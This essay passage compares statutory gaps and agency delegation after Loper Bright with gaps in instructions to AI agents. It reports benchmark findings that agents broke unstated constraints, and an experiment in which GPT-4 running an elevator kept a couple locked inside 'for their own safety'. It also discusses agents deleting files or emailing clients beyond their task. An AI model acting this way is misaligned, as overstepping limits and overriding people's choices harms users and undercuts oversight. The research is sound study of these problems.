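The staffers doubted that ambiguity generally signals a wish to delegate, but 88 percent said that authorizing an agency to make rules through public notice and comment was always or often relevant to whether drafters meant the agency to fill gaps. One person said it was rarely relevant, and nobody said it was never relevant.

Sixty percent agreed that a statute's subject matter affects whether drafters want the agency to fill gaps, and 17 percent disagreed. Some volunteered that they write criminal laws more tightly and leave more room in foreign affairs. Others cared more about the type of question than the subject, saying they leave technical points to agencies and try to settle controversial ones in the text.

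These answers suggest that a judge could learn more from the agency's powers and the nature of the question than from the form of the gap. This approach and Hoopes's can lead to opposite results. The staffers' answers favor letting the parks department decide whether delivery vans may stop at the river bank or the savings bank, because that is a detail of running a park. Hoopes would send the question to a judge because "bank" is ambiguous. If a vague word in a statute raised a major question of policy, Hoopes would generally favor the agency, and most of the staffers would not.

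Rulemaking power is less informative than the 88 percent figure suggests. The staffers called it relevant, which is weaker than calling it sufficient, and an agency that can make rules under a statute can usually make them for the whole program. Rulemaking power therefore helps a judge tell one agency or statute from another, but not one gap from another in the same statute. Current law may also give it little weight. In Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, a speaker named Judkins told a panel that a general grant of rulemaking power no longer triggers deference unless it also gives the agency some discretion.

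Judges cannot see some of the other signals. Several staffers said that how much they delegate depends on whether they trust the head of the agency. One recalled that drafters wrote a 2008 consumer safety law in great detail because the agency had been having problems. In the second part of their study, Gluck and Bressman reported that staffers discuss what statutes mean mainly with agencies, not courts, and use signals that courts do not consider. These staffers might say that an agency should "fill" a gap and mean only that it should fill it first, not that a judge must accept the result. But 31 percent of the staffers volunteered that ambiguity leads courts to defer.

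Statutory text contains other signals that courts have overlooked. When a statute involves several agencies, drafters write that one shall act "in consultation with" another to show which is in charge, or that they shall act "jointly" to show that they share the authority. Gluck and Bressman found at least 125 statutes that used such phrases about rulemaking, but no federal decision that relied on the phrases to settle which agency's reading should get deference.

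### Preferences and readings

Recognizing a gap may be harder than it sounds, because people tend to find a law clear when they like what the clear reading would require. *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, reports a survey of nearly 1,000 law students; its abstract appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*. Policy preferences strongly biased the students' answers when they were asked whether a statute was "ambiguous" in their own minds. The bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers of English would probably agree on the text's meaning.

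In a follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. They gave the students unclear statutes from Supreme Court cases, along with each side's arguments. In one case, the students had to decide whether a drug dealer who offered to trade his gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm in a drug crime, which carried extra prison time. In another, a man had lied on a security form that his employer sent to the Defense Department. The students had to decide whether a law against false statements required him to know that the matter was within the government's jurisdiction.

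The students first said which result they preferred as policy, then tried to set that preference aside and interpret the text. Their readings still followed their preferences, whether they were asked about the words' ordinary meaning or the drafters' intent. They also tended to predict that courts would do what they themselves preferred. Again, their preferences had less influence when they were asked how ordinary readers would understand the statute. The results were much the same from case to case, which matters here because the cases involved different kinds of uncertainty. In the case of the lie on the form, the doubt is how far "knowingly" reaches, which is a syntactic ambiguity. A lawyer could call "used" either vague or ambiguous.

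Judges, unlike first-semester students, have had years of practice at separating law from preference. The influence may also run partly the other way, since a student who reads a statute as covering the gun trade may come to think that it should cover it. Still, Farnsworth and colleagues describe a general feature of human thinking, which becoming a judge is unlikely to remove completely.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people can reliably tell vague wording from ambiguous wording, but their opinion of an agency's rule could easily bias them. A judge who dislikes the rule has a reason to call the wording ambiguous, because she may then choose between the meanings herself, and one who likes it has a reason to call the wording vague. To guard against this, a judge might ask how ordinary readers would describe the doubt. They would probably agree that "bank" has two meanings, but they might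 disagree about whether "used" is ambiguous or vague.

A rule that treats every gap as a delegation has the same problem, because a judge still has to decide whether there is a gap. Barnett, Boyd and Walker write in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* that the Supreme Court adopted *Chevron* partly to keep politics out of these cases, but scholars have documented the influence of politics on appeals courts since then.

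### Counting agency wins

The evidence from real judges comes mostly from counts of who won. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covers 1,558 agency interpretations in published appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time with *Chevron* deference, 56 percent under *Skidmore*, where judges give an agency's view more or less weight depending on how well reasoned it is, and 38.5 percent under fresh review.

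The results within *Chevron* cases are more informative about how judges recognize gaps. In 30 percent of these cases, judges stopped at the first step because they found that Congress had clearly answered the question. Agencies won 39 percent of those, almost exactly their success rate under fresh review. In the other 70 percent, where judges found the statute unclear, agencies won 93.8 percent. Whether a judge found a gap therefore strongly predicted the outcome, but this does not prove that the finding caused it, because a judge who already thought an agency was wrong could say so most easily by calling the statute clear.

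Courts also differed on when to use the doctrine. The appeals court in Washington applied *Chevron* to 88.6 percent of the interpretations in the study, and the Sixth Circuit applied it to 60.7 percent. The two courts hear different cases, which may explain part of the difference. But deciding whether *Chevron* applied was also a way of sorting disputes, and although judges had guidance from the Supreme Court, these rates give little reason to think they all did it alike.

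The choice of doctrine seems to have mattered much less at the Supreme Court. An earlier study of its decisions from 1984 to 2006, which Barnett and Walker cite, found that agencies won 76.2 percent of the time under *Chevron* and 66 percent under fresh review. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) is more skeptical about the doctrine's effects across all courts. Stiglitz used language models to identify the outcomes of about 500,000 published decisions since 1875, after legal experts had labeled a sample by hand. Agencies did not consistently do better when the law became more deferential, either after 1937 or after 1984.

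This does not necessarily contradict Barnett and Walker, who compared different cases from the same years, while Stiglitz compared different periods. Win rates can also stay flat when a doctrine matters a great deal, because agencies that know courts will defer may adopt bolder readings and lose about as often as before. Stiglitz tried to allow for such changes by calculating best-case and worst-case estimates, but admits that some of the doubt may be impossible to remove.

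Stiglitz thinks that judges' limited time matters more than doctrine. Courts cannot examine most disputes from scratch, so they have reason to go along with the agency whatever the official test. In the few cases that judges care about, any test leaves them enough room to reach the result they want. If that is right, sorting gaps more finely would change fewer results than its supporters hope.

### Courts since *Loper Bright*

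Under *Loper Bright*, judges must now decide which statutes grant discretion, and they have had many chances to do so. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted more than 400 citations of the ruling in its first six months, compared with about 450 citations of *Chevron* in an average year.

The most detailed count is the Center for Progressive Reform's study of 91 lower-court cases. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) divides the cases by how the court reached its decision.

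| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent already settled the question | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |

Courts found a grant of discretion in about one in five cases, not counting the five that a precedent settled. Under *Chevron*, according to Barnett and Walker, they reached the deferential second step in seven out of ten. The two groups of cases are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large and fits Roberts's view that most gaps are not delegations.

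Courts may not have a consistent way to identify the indeterminate terms that delegate discretion. Goodwin and Holm list terms that judges could arguably have treated as granting discretion but did not, including "offense" and "crime of child abuse". "Crime of child abuse" has many borderline cases. Stephenson, who proposed his test partly because *Loper Bright* gave little guidance, expects hundreds of cases in which the agency claims flexibility and its opponent argues for a single best meaning.

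Judges also disagree about how much weight to give an agency's views once they have decided that the agency has no discretion. Goodwin and Holm found that some courts treat *Skidmore* as optional, some apply it only to questions within the agency's expertise, and a few seem to think they must always apply it. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported a similar split among appeals courts. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because agencies won 53 percent of the 15 cases in which courts used some part of *Skidmore*, about the same as in all 49 cases.

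Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax lawyer who spoke on the same panel as Judkins, however, said agencies' win rates had been "pretty consistent" since the ruling. She may have been thinking of a different set of cases. The study's estimate of 57 percent, based on 91 cases, could also be off by about ten points in either direction by chance.

### What mistakes cost

The survey allows a rough comparison between a fixed rule and sorting questions into everyday and major ones. Suppose Congress wants the agency to decide 95 percent of everyday questions, in line with the answers about details and expertise, and 28 percent of major ones. This treats the share of staffers who gave an answer as the share of gaps for which it is true, which is crude, but nothing better is available. The table shows how often each approach would match Congress's wishes. The last column gives the share of questions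 that judges could misclassify before sorting did no better than always deferring.

| Share of disputes that are major | Agency always decides | Judge always decides | Perfect sorting | Sorting errors that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 18% | 90% | 11% |
| 40% | 68% | 32% | 86% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 45% | 81% | 42% |

If most disputes are routine, judges would have to sort almost nine questions in ten correctly to do better than *Chevron*'s simple rule. Sorting becomes more attractive as the share of major questions rises. That share is probably higher in court than in an agency's daily work, because people tend to sue over what matters to them. Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen report in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* that opponents have challenged the most controversial readings of health law.

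The table counts every mistake equally. If a mistake about who decides a major question did five times the harm of one about an everyday question, the limit in the first row would rise from 11 percent to 38 percent. That is a fair reason for courts to look more closely when the stakes are high, but Gluck and Bressman warn that courts may struggle to tell a major question from an everyday one.

Sorting questions into kinds adds expense and uncertainty that the table leaves out. Both sides will spend money arguing about the category, and a company cannot plan around a regulation until it knows how a court will classify the question. Goodwin and Holm already advise agencies to argue that the key terms are ambiguous or grant discretion, and challengers to argue that they are clear. Justice Scalia preferred a fixed rule largely to avoid this sort of uncertainty.

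Critics of *Chevron* replied that it created uncertainty of its own by letting agencies change their minds. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, studied two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed their readings. The repeated reversals over net neutrality were therefore unusual. Still, a reversal can be expensive, and companies may have been unsure whether a regulation would last even if it was never reversed.

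Lower courts can no longer treat every gap as a delegation, so they must either sort the gaps or almost never find a delegation. Sorting does much better in the table. Even a judge who sorted by tossing a coin would match Congress's wishes half the time, which is more often than a judge who always decided for herself would in any of the three rows. Roberts would answer that the Administrative Procedure Act gives judges the job of deciding, whatever staffers say they want. But he accepted that some statutes grant discretion, and a judge who never finds such a grant will misread them.

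## The same kinds of gap in instructions to AI

Everyday orders leave things out, as statutes do. In the nineteenth-century book *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counted eight things the servant must work out for himself. He should go soon, once his other jobs are done; use the money for the meat, not keep it as a present; buy the sort of meat the household usually puts in soup; get the best he can at a fair price; go to the usual butcher or one close by; bring back the change; do nothing nasty to the meat on the way home; and treat it as the family's, not his own. If the housekeeper had spelled all this out, each point would have needed explaining in turn. "Where would be the end?" Lieber asked. He thought a speaker must at some stage trust the listener's common sense and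 good faith.

The servant has hardly any discretion. The household's habits settle nearly every point, and he would be wrong to walk to a butcher across town. The housekeeper leaves him only small choices, such as which piece of meat to take from the counter. Lieber denied that there could be "two true meanings in any text", a view close to Chief Justice Roberts's.

But Lieber also saw that some questions lie beyond what a text expresses, and he called the reasoning that answers them "construction". He described a man who made a fortune in America and left a large sum to his nephew Thomas Cumming in England. The nephew had already died, leaving a child, also called Thomas Cumming, of whom the uncle had never heard. The uncle cannot have meant the child, but Lieber would still have given him the money because the will showed that the uncle wanted it to go to the English side of the family.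 Robinson adds similar surprises to the soup story, where the usual meat turns out to be unhealthy or somebody at the table is allergic to it.

AI agents now receive orders much like the housekeeper's. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as opening, editing and moving files. Researchers have begun to borrow from law to guide such systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists methods of legal interpretation as one of three directions for this work.

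### Tidying a shared folder

Suppose Ruth and Omar manage a company's events team. They give an AI agent access to the team's shared folder and write:

> Tidy the folder. Archive old drafts. Move signed contracts and quotes to Finance. Keep client emails for as long as appropriate.

"Old" is vague. Suppose the agent archives every draft that nobody has opened for six months, and Ruth would have preferred four. She can tell it to use four next time, but she cannot fairly say that it got the instruction wrong. She chose a loose word, left the agent to apply it, and can restore a draft in seconds. She has delegated the choice within limits, since nobody would call last Tuesday's draft old. The agent also has to check for existing guidance before it chooses. If the company has a written policy that a draft is old after a year, the agent has nothing to decide.

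"Signed contracts and quotes" has the same syntactic ambiguity as the council's "motorized scooters and bicycles". Unsigned quotes go to Finance on one reading and stay where they are on the other. Ruth knew which she meant when she wrote the sentence, so there is a correct reading for the agent to find. If the Finance folder already holds three hundred unsigned quotes, she almost certainly meant to include them. If nothing in the files helps, the agent can ask, or can act on the reading that would be easier to undo. A wrong guess is still a mistake, even if it was reasonable.

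The instruction doesn't mention deleting files, and the agent finds two thousand duplicate photographs that take up most of the space. "Tidy" might cover deletion, since people who tidy a desk throw things away, but the other verbs in the instruction are "archive", "move" and "keep", and somebody who wanted files destroyed would probably have said so. As with the power plants and the mediation board, silence on how to do a job leaves room for choice but does not create a new job. The agent may name the subfolders as it likes, but it may not write to clients to ask whether they still want their quotes, even if its account can send email. People often give software wider access than a job needs, so the agent's ability to delete a file is weak evidence that Ruth wants it to.

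The clause on client emails is a compromise. Ruth wanted to keep them for seven years in case of a dispute, Omar wanted to delete them after one year to protect clients' privacy, and they settled on "as long as appropriate". Neither manager meant to let a computer program settle the disagreement. Perhaps each expected it to take their side, or perhaps they just wanted to end the discussion. But an agent that sees only the text would take the clause for the plainest delegation in the instruction, since "appropriate" is one of the words for which Roberts made an exception. The agent can still see that Omar can later delete any email it keeps, whereas Ruth cannot recover one it deletes, so it should keep the emails for now. Because this gives Ruth what she wants in the meantime, the agent should also tell both managers that it has left the question open.

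The unforeseen circumstance is a program that the accounts department installed last night, which reads the company's prices from a file in the drafts subfolder. The file is a draft that nobody has edited for two years, so "archive old drafts" plainly covers it, but moving it would stop the company's invoices. Ruth never imagined this case, so she has no policy on it for the agent to discover. She did put the agent in charge of tidying, and that job, like the caretaker's, reasonably includes leaving one file where it is and explaining why, but not rewriting the accounts program.

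In one of these last two cases, the wording suggests a delegation that the managers did not intend. In the other, it gives no sign of a gap, even though moving the file would do real damage.

### Experiments with one right answer

Researchers usually study such gaps by taking a complete instruction and removing part of it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information and inputs needed to produce it, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its information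 and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Automatic checks recorded whether the agent finished the job and, separately, whether it respected the constraints. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both.

| Gap in the instruction | Finished the job | Respected the constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
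| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did, whether the gap was in the goals, context or constraints. Gaps in the constraints reduced compliance with them by 73 points but completion by only 2, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but broke a constraint in every run they finished.

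That zero is less damning than it looks, because the checks applied every constraint in the complete version, including any that the agent had never seen. In a scheduling task, for example, the researchers deleted a ban on access from the request but still failed an agent that accessed what the ban had covered. In another task, the complete version asked for a precise count of the lines in a file, while the ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary. A request for a suitable summary normally leaves the choice of summary to whoever writes it, but an agent that chose anything other than the line count failed.

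Huang and colleagues' scoring therefore treats no gap as a delegation. It works like a court that looks for the best reading and gives no weight to the agency's view, except that this court knows the right answer beforehand. This is a sensible way to measure the harm a gap does when the user wanted something particular. It cannot show how often agents overstep, because an agent that misread an order gets the same mark as one that made a reasonable choice the order left open. It also does not test the view that vague words delegate and ambiguous ones don't, because the "ambiguous" versions include both kinds of wording.

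In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about one in ten runs on incomplete tasks, and in the fourth in about one in four, but nobody answered them. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by giving each run that contained a question the average result that the same model and harness had achieved on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, overtaking the 31.6 percent for an ambiguous goal, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing.

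So agents sometimes notice when their instructions omit what to produce, but seldom notice when they omit what to avoid. An agent tidying the shared folder would probably be more likely to ask what "tidy" means than whether it may delete the photographs. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data it may use.

### Which missing details matter

A user who had to answer a question about every missing detail would, like the housekeeper, never finish explaining. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to rank the details. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces and scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could infer it from the other pieces). A piece's priority is its criticality multiplied by one minus its guessability.

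In the shared folder, the location of the Finance folder is critical but easy to guess, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The time limit for client emails is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The order of the subfolders is impossible to guess but hardly matters, so its priority is 0 × (1 − 0) = 0.

The two zeros mean different things. The location of the Finance folder has a right answer, which the agent can get from context, so it has nothing to decide. Context doesn't settle the order of the subfolders, and Ruth doesn't care about it, so the agent may choose any order. Pu and colleagues wanted to find gaps that make agents fail, and the formula does that well enough. Finding delegations would require keeping the two scores separate. A detail that is hard to guess and unimportant to the user is the best candidate for delegation, while the agent should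 ask about one that is hard to guess and important.

The scores came from a language model, so Pu and colleagues checked the results by running agents. They made 233 incomplete versions of office tasks, choosing what to remove partly by its priority. The agents failed every time on 146 of them, sometimes succeeded, with varying results, on 54, and reliably supplied the missing detail on 15. Pu and colleagues threw out the other 18 because the shortened instruction had become a sensible task of its own. For example, if a request for a list of customers aged 18 to 34 loses the ages, it becomes a clear request for a list of all customers, and an agent has no reason to suspect a gap. A judge would be in the same position if the council's clerk had left out a clause and the rest of the rule still made sense.

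*LHAW* also complicates the finding that missing information does more harm than ambiguity. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase like "the file" often led agents to assume confidently but wrongly that they knew which file was meant, whereas deleting the detail could make them notice the gap and ask. This partly fits the estimate in *AM-Bench*. Once agents got credit for their questions, they did better with missing goals than with ambiguous ones, but still did worse with missing context or constraints.

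Asking questions helped a great deal when someone was there to reply. On one set of tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve with complete instructions, it solved 39 percent after Pu and colleagues removed two details, and 81 percent when it could also question a simulated user. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, and Google's Gemini models asked too few.

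### Rules for every conversation

Developers also write general rules for their models to follow with every user. These are closer to statutes than Ruth's note is, because a group of people writes them in advance for cases that nobody can list. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how a model can apply such a rule oddly. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They told it that it was running an elevator during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It let them out only after being told that some time had passed.

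Some developers use written principles to train AI models. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and developers use its judgments to train the final model. If a principle has several reasonable readings, what the final model learns depends on which one the judging model happens to use.

He and colleagues measured how often readings differ by having five openly available models judge whether AI answers complied with 56 rules from an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude. The answers came from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85 percent. Grundfest and Pritchard had looked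 for the same sort of disagreement among trial judges, with far fewer cases.

The models were also biased toward extending rules to cases the text did not address. Where a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five sided with the broad one more often. They agreed least with restrictive approaches such as the omitted-case canon, under which a judge does not extend a text to cases it leaves out. It does not follow that a model would read its own powers broadly, since these rules mostly restrict what it may say.

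He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to give the judges instructions for interpreting the rules. They wrote twelve, one narrow, one broad and ten adapted from the canons courts use to interpret statutes, and tested them on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who reach each verdict. This is 0 when the judges are unanimous, about 0.72 when five judges split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. Judges with no interpretive instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. But a canon that reduced disagreement on one rule could be useless for another, so a developer could not use the same canon for every rule.

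The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as an agency does when it turns a loose statute into a detailed regulation. He and colleagues worked on five more rules and had a single model judge each conversation under each of twelve reading instructions. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept whichever produced the least disagreement, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In another version, they trained the smaller model, rewarding it for agreement among the readings and for staying close to the original text.

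Disagreement fell for all five rules. For a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity," it had averaged 0.413, about what it would be if one reading in twelve dissented in every conversation. The new wording, which told the model to prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity, lowered the average to 0.033, about what it would be if one reading in twelve dissented in only one conversation in twelve. The averages for the other four rules fell from between 0.265 and 0.345 to between 0.016 and 0.096.

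Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. They may have underestimated the change. A rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must "not promote or condone" it. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader would fail it under the old rule and pass it under the new one. Two of the other revisions likewise turned a duty to respect certain rights into a ban on violating them. Much of the improvement probably comes from this change, which settles what a rule requires of answers unrelated to its subject.

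He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among readers does not guarantee that a rule matches what its drafters wanted. Their method also removes gaps whether or not they were deliberate. If a developer chose a loose word so that the model could weigh each conversation, rewriting the rule until twelve readings agree removes that discretion. They accept this loss because courts have precedents, appeals and drafting records to keep loose rules under control, and AI training has nothing comparable.

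### The developers' own default rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. These documents set rules and also supply a default for handling gaps in everyone else's instructions, much as *Chevron* once did for gaps in statutes.

OpenAI issued the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need sound judgment for cases that their instructions do not cover, but must still serve what people intend and accept their oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context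 as evidence of what people want. A model that does this well would have something like the servant's knowledge of his household.

In a March 2026 article, OpenAI said that when an instruction leaves out details, an agent should fill them in and keep the side effects of its actions under control. The article also said that benefiting humanity is the company's aim and not "a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A gap therefore gives the model some choice of means but does not let it add purposes of its own.

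Anthropic replaced its constitution for Claude in January 2026. One reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) deals with gaps at two levels. One is the instructions of an operator, a company that builds a product on Claude. If these instructions are ambiguous or conflict, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation, and if one of the conflicting instructions is more cautious, it should lean toward that one. If the instructions do not address a situation, Claude should lean toward helping, within the spirit of the instructions.

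The other level is the constitution itself, which leaves many questions open. On those questions, Claude should choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, using the text, its explanations and Anthropic's wider intentions. Roberts read the Affordable Care Act in a similar way in *King v. Burwell*. Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. It wants Claude to follow them while recognizing that Anthropic's "deeper intention" is for Claude to behave safely and ethically.

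Neither company has fully adopted any of the three positions on statutes. When an instruction is ambiguous, both want the model to find out what the person meant, which is how Roberts would have a judge read a statute. When an instruction omits details, both let the model choose them within the purpose of the task. They differ mainly in situations that nobody foresaw, where OpenAI puts more weight on what people intend and Anthropic puts more on Claude's own sense of what is safe and ethical. This difference may have little effect on most requests, and it has narrowed now that OpenAI also organizes its document around values.

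The harder problem is teaching a model to apply either document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy. He complained that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do not help a model in difficult cases. Neither document could help Ruth's agent with the client emails unless somebody told the agent that she and Omar disagreed.

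### Where the comparison with statutes breaks down

When Congress delegates a question, a court must accept the agency's reasonable answer. Normally no court is involved when Ruth instructs her agent, so she can change the six-month cutoff if she dislikes it, whether or not she delegated the choice. Delegation still matters because it affects whether the agent should have asked first and whether Ruth can fairly call the result a mistake.

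The closest thing to a court here is whatever scores an agent's work in testing or training. The checks in *AM-Bench* allow no discretion. Training agents against checks like these would teach them that every gap has one right answer, while accepting any reasonable result would teach them to use their judgment. Either lesson could do harm if agents applied it to the wrong kind of gap.

Without a court, the agent must also judge the limits of its own authority. In the dispute over *Loper Bright*, both sides accepted that a court should decide whether Congress had delegated a question. Ruth will usually find out what her agent decided only after the photographs are gone. Sunstein's worry about foxes guarding henhouses therefore applies more strongly here, and the agent has good reason to read the limits of its job narrowly even while it settles small details freely. Ruth can also set a limit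 in advance by giving the agent an account that cannot delete anything.

Justice Kagan's reasons for trusting agencies apply only partly to an AI agent. The agent may well know better than Ruth which file formats will still open in ten years, but she knows better which clients are likely to sue. Accountability is a reason against deferring to the agent. An agency answers to a president whom voters chose, which was a reason to let it make policy. Nobody elected the agent, and if it loses a contract, the client will blame Ruth.

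An AI agent can also ask what its instructions mean much more easily than a judge can. Robinson remarks that the soup problem gets simpler if the servants can phone the housekeeper. Judges rarely have that option. American courts refuse to hear legislators testify about what they meant, and a French revolutionary law that made judges send unclear statutes back to the legislature did not last long. Ruth's agent can message her, and if she has no view on the price file, she is entitled to decide then.

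That reduces but does not remove the need for a presumption about gaps. Pu and colleagues point out that every question interrupts someone and delays the work, and that too many questions erode the user's trust. Agents are also poor judges of when to hold back. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one of which the agent should carry out and one of which it should refuse or query. The best model got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs. An agent also cannot ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, in logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

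A gap is also easier to interpret when the instruction has a single author. Manning doubts that 535 members of Congress can share an intention on a hard question, but Ruth can certainly have one about unsigned quotes, so a search for what she meant will often succeed. It can still fail if she did not think far enough ahead. Thomas Cumming's uncle wrote his will alone, and he had no intention about a child he did not know existed. Many instructions to AI also have more than one author. Ruth and Omar wrote their instruction together, and the agent reads it alongside rules from the company that trained the model and perhaps from another that built the product.

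Developers can also publish a default rule before anyone relies on it. Justice Scalia defended *Chevron* on the ground that Congress would know the rule and could draft statutes with it in mind. That defense depends on drafters knowing the rule, and most of the congressional staffers whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed did know *Chevron*. Most people who ask an AI to tidy a folder have surely never opened OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Even if they had, they could not have relied on it fully, because the 2025 version included a warning that the models then in use did not yet fully reflect it. Scalia could accept a presumption that did not match what Congress wanted, as long as it was clear. But a developer's default needs to be close to what users would expect anyway, because users who don't know the default can't correct for it.
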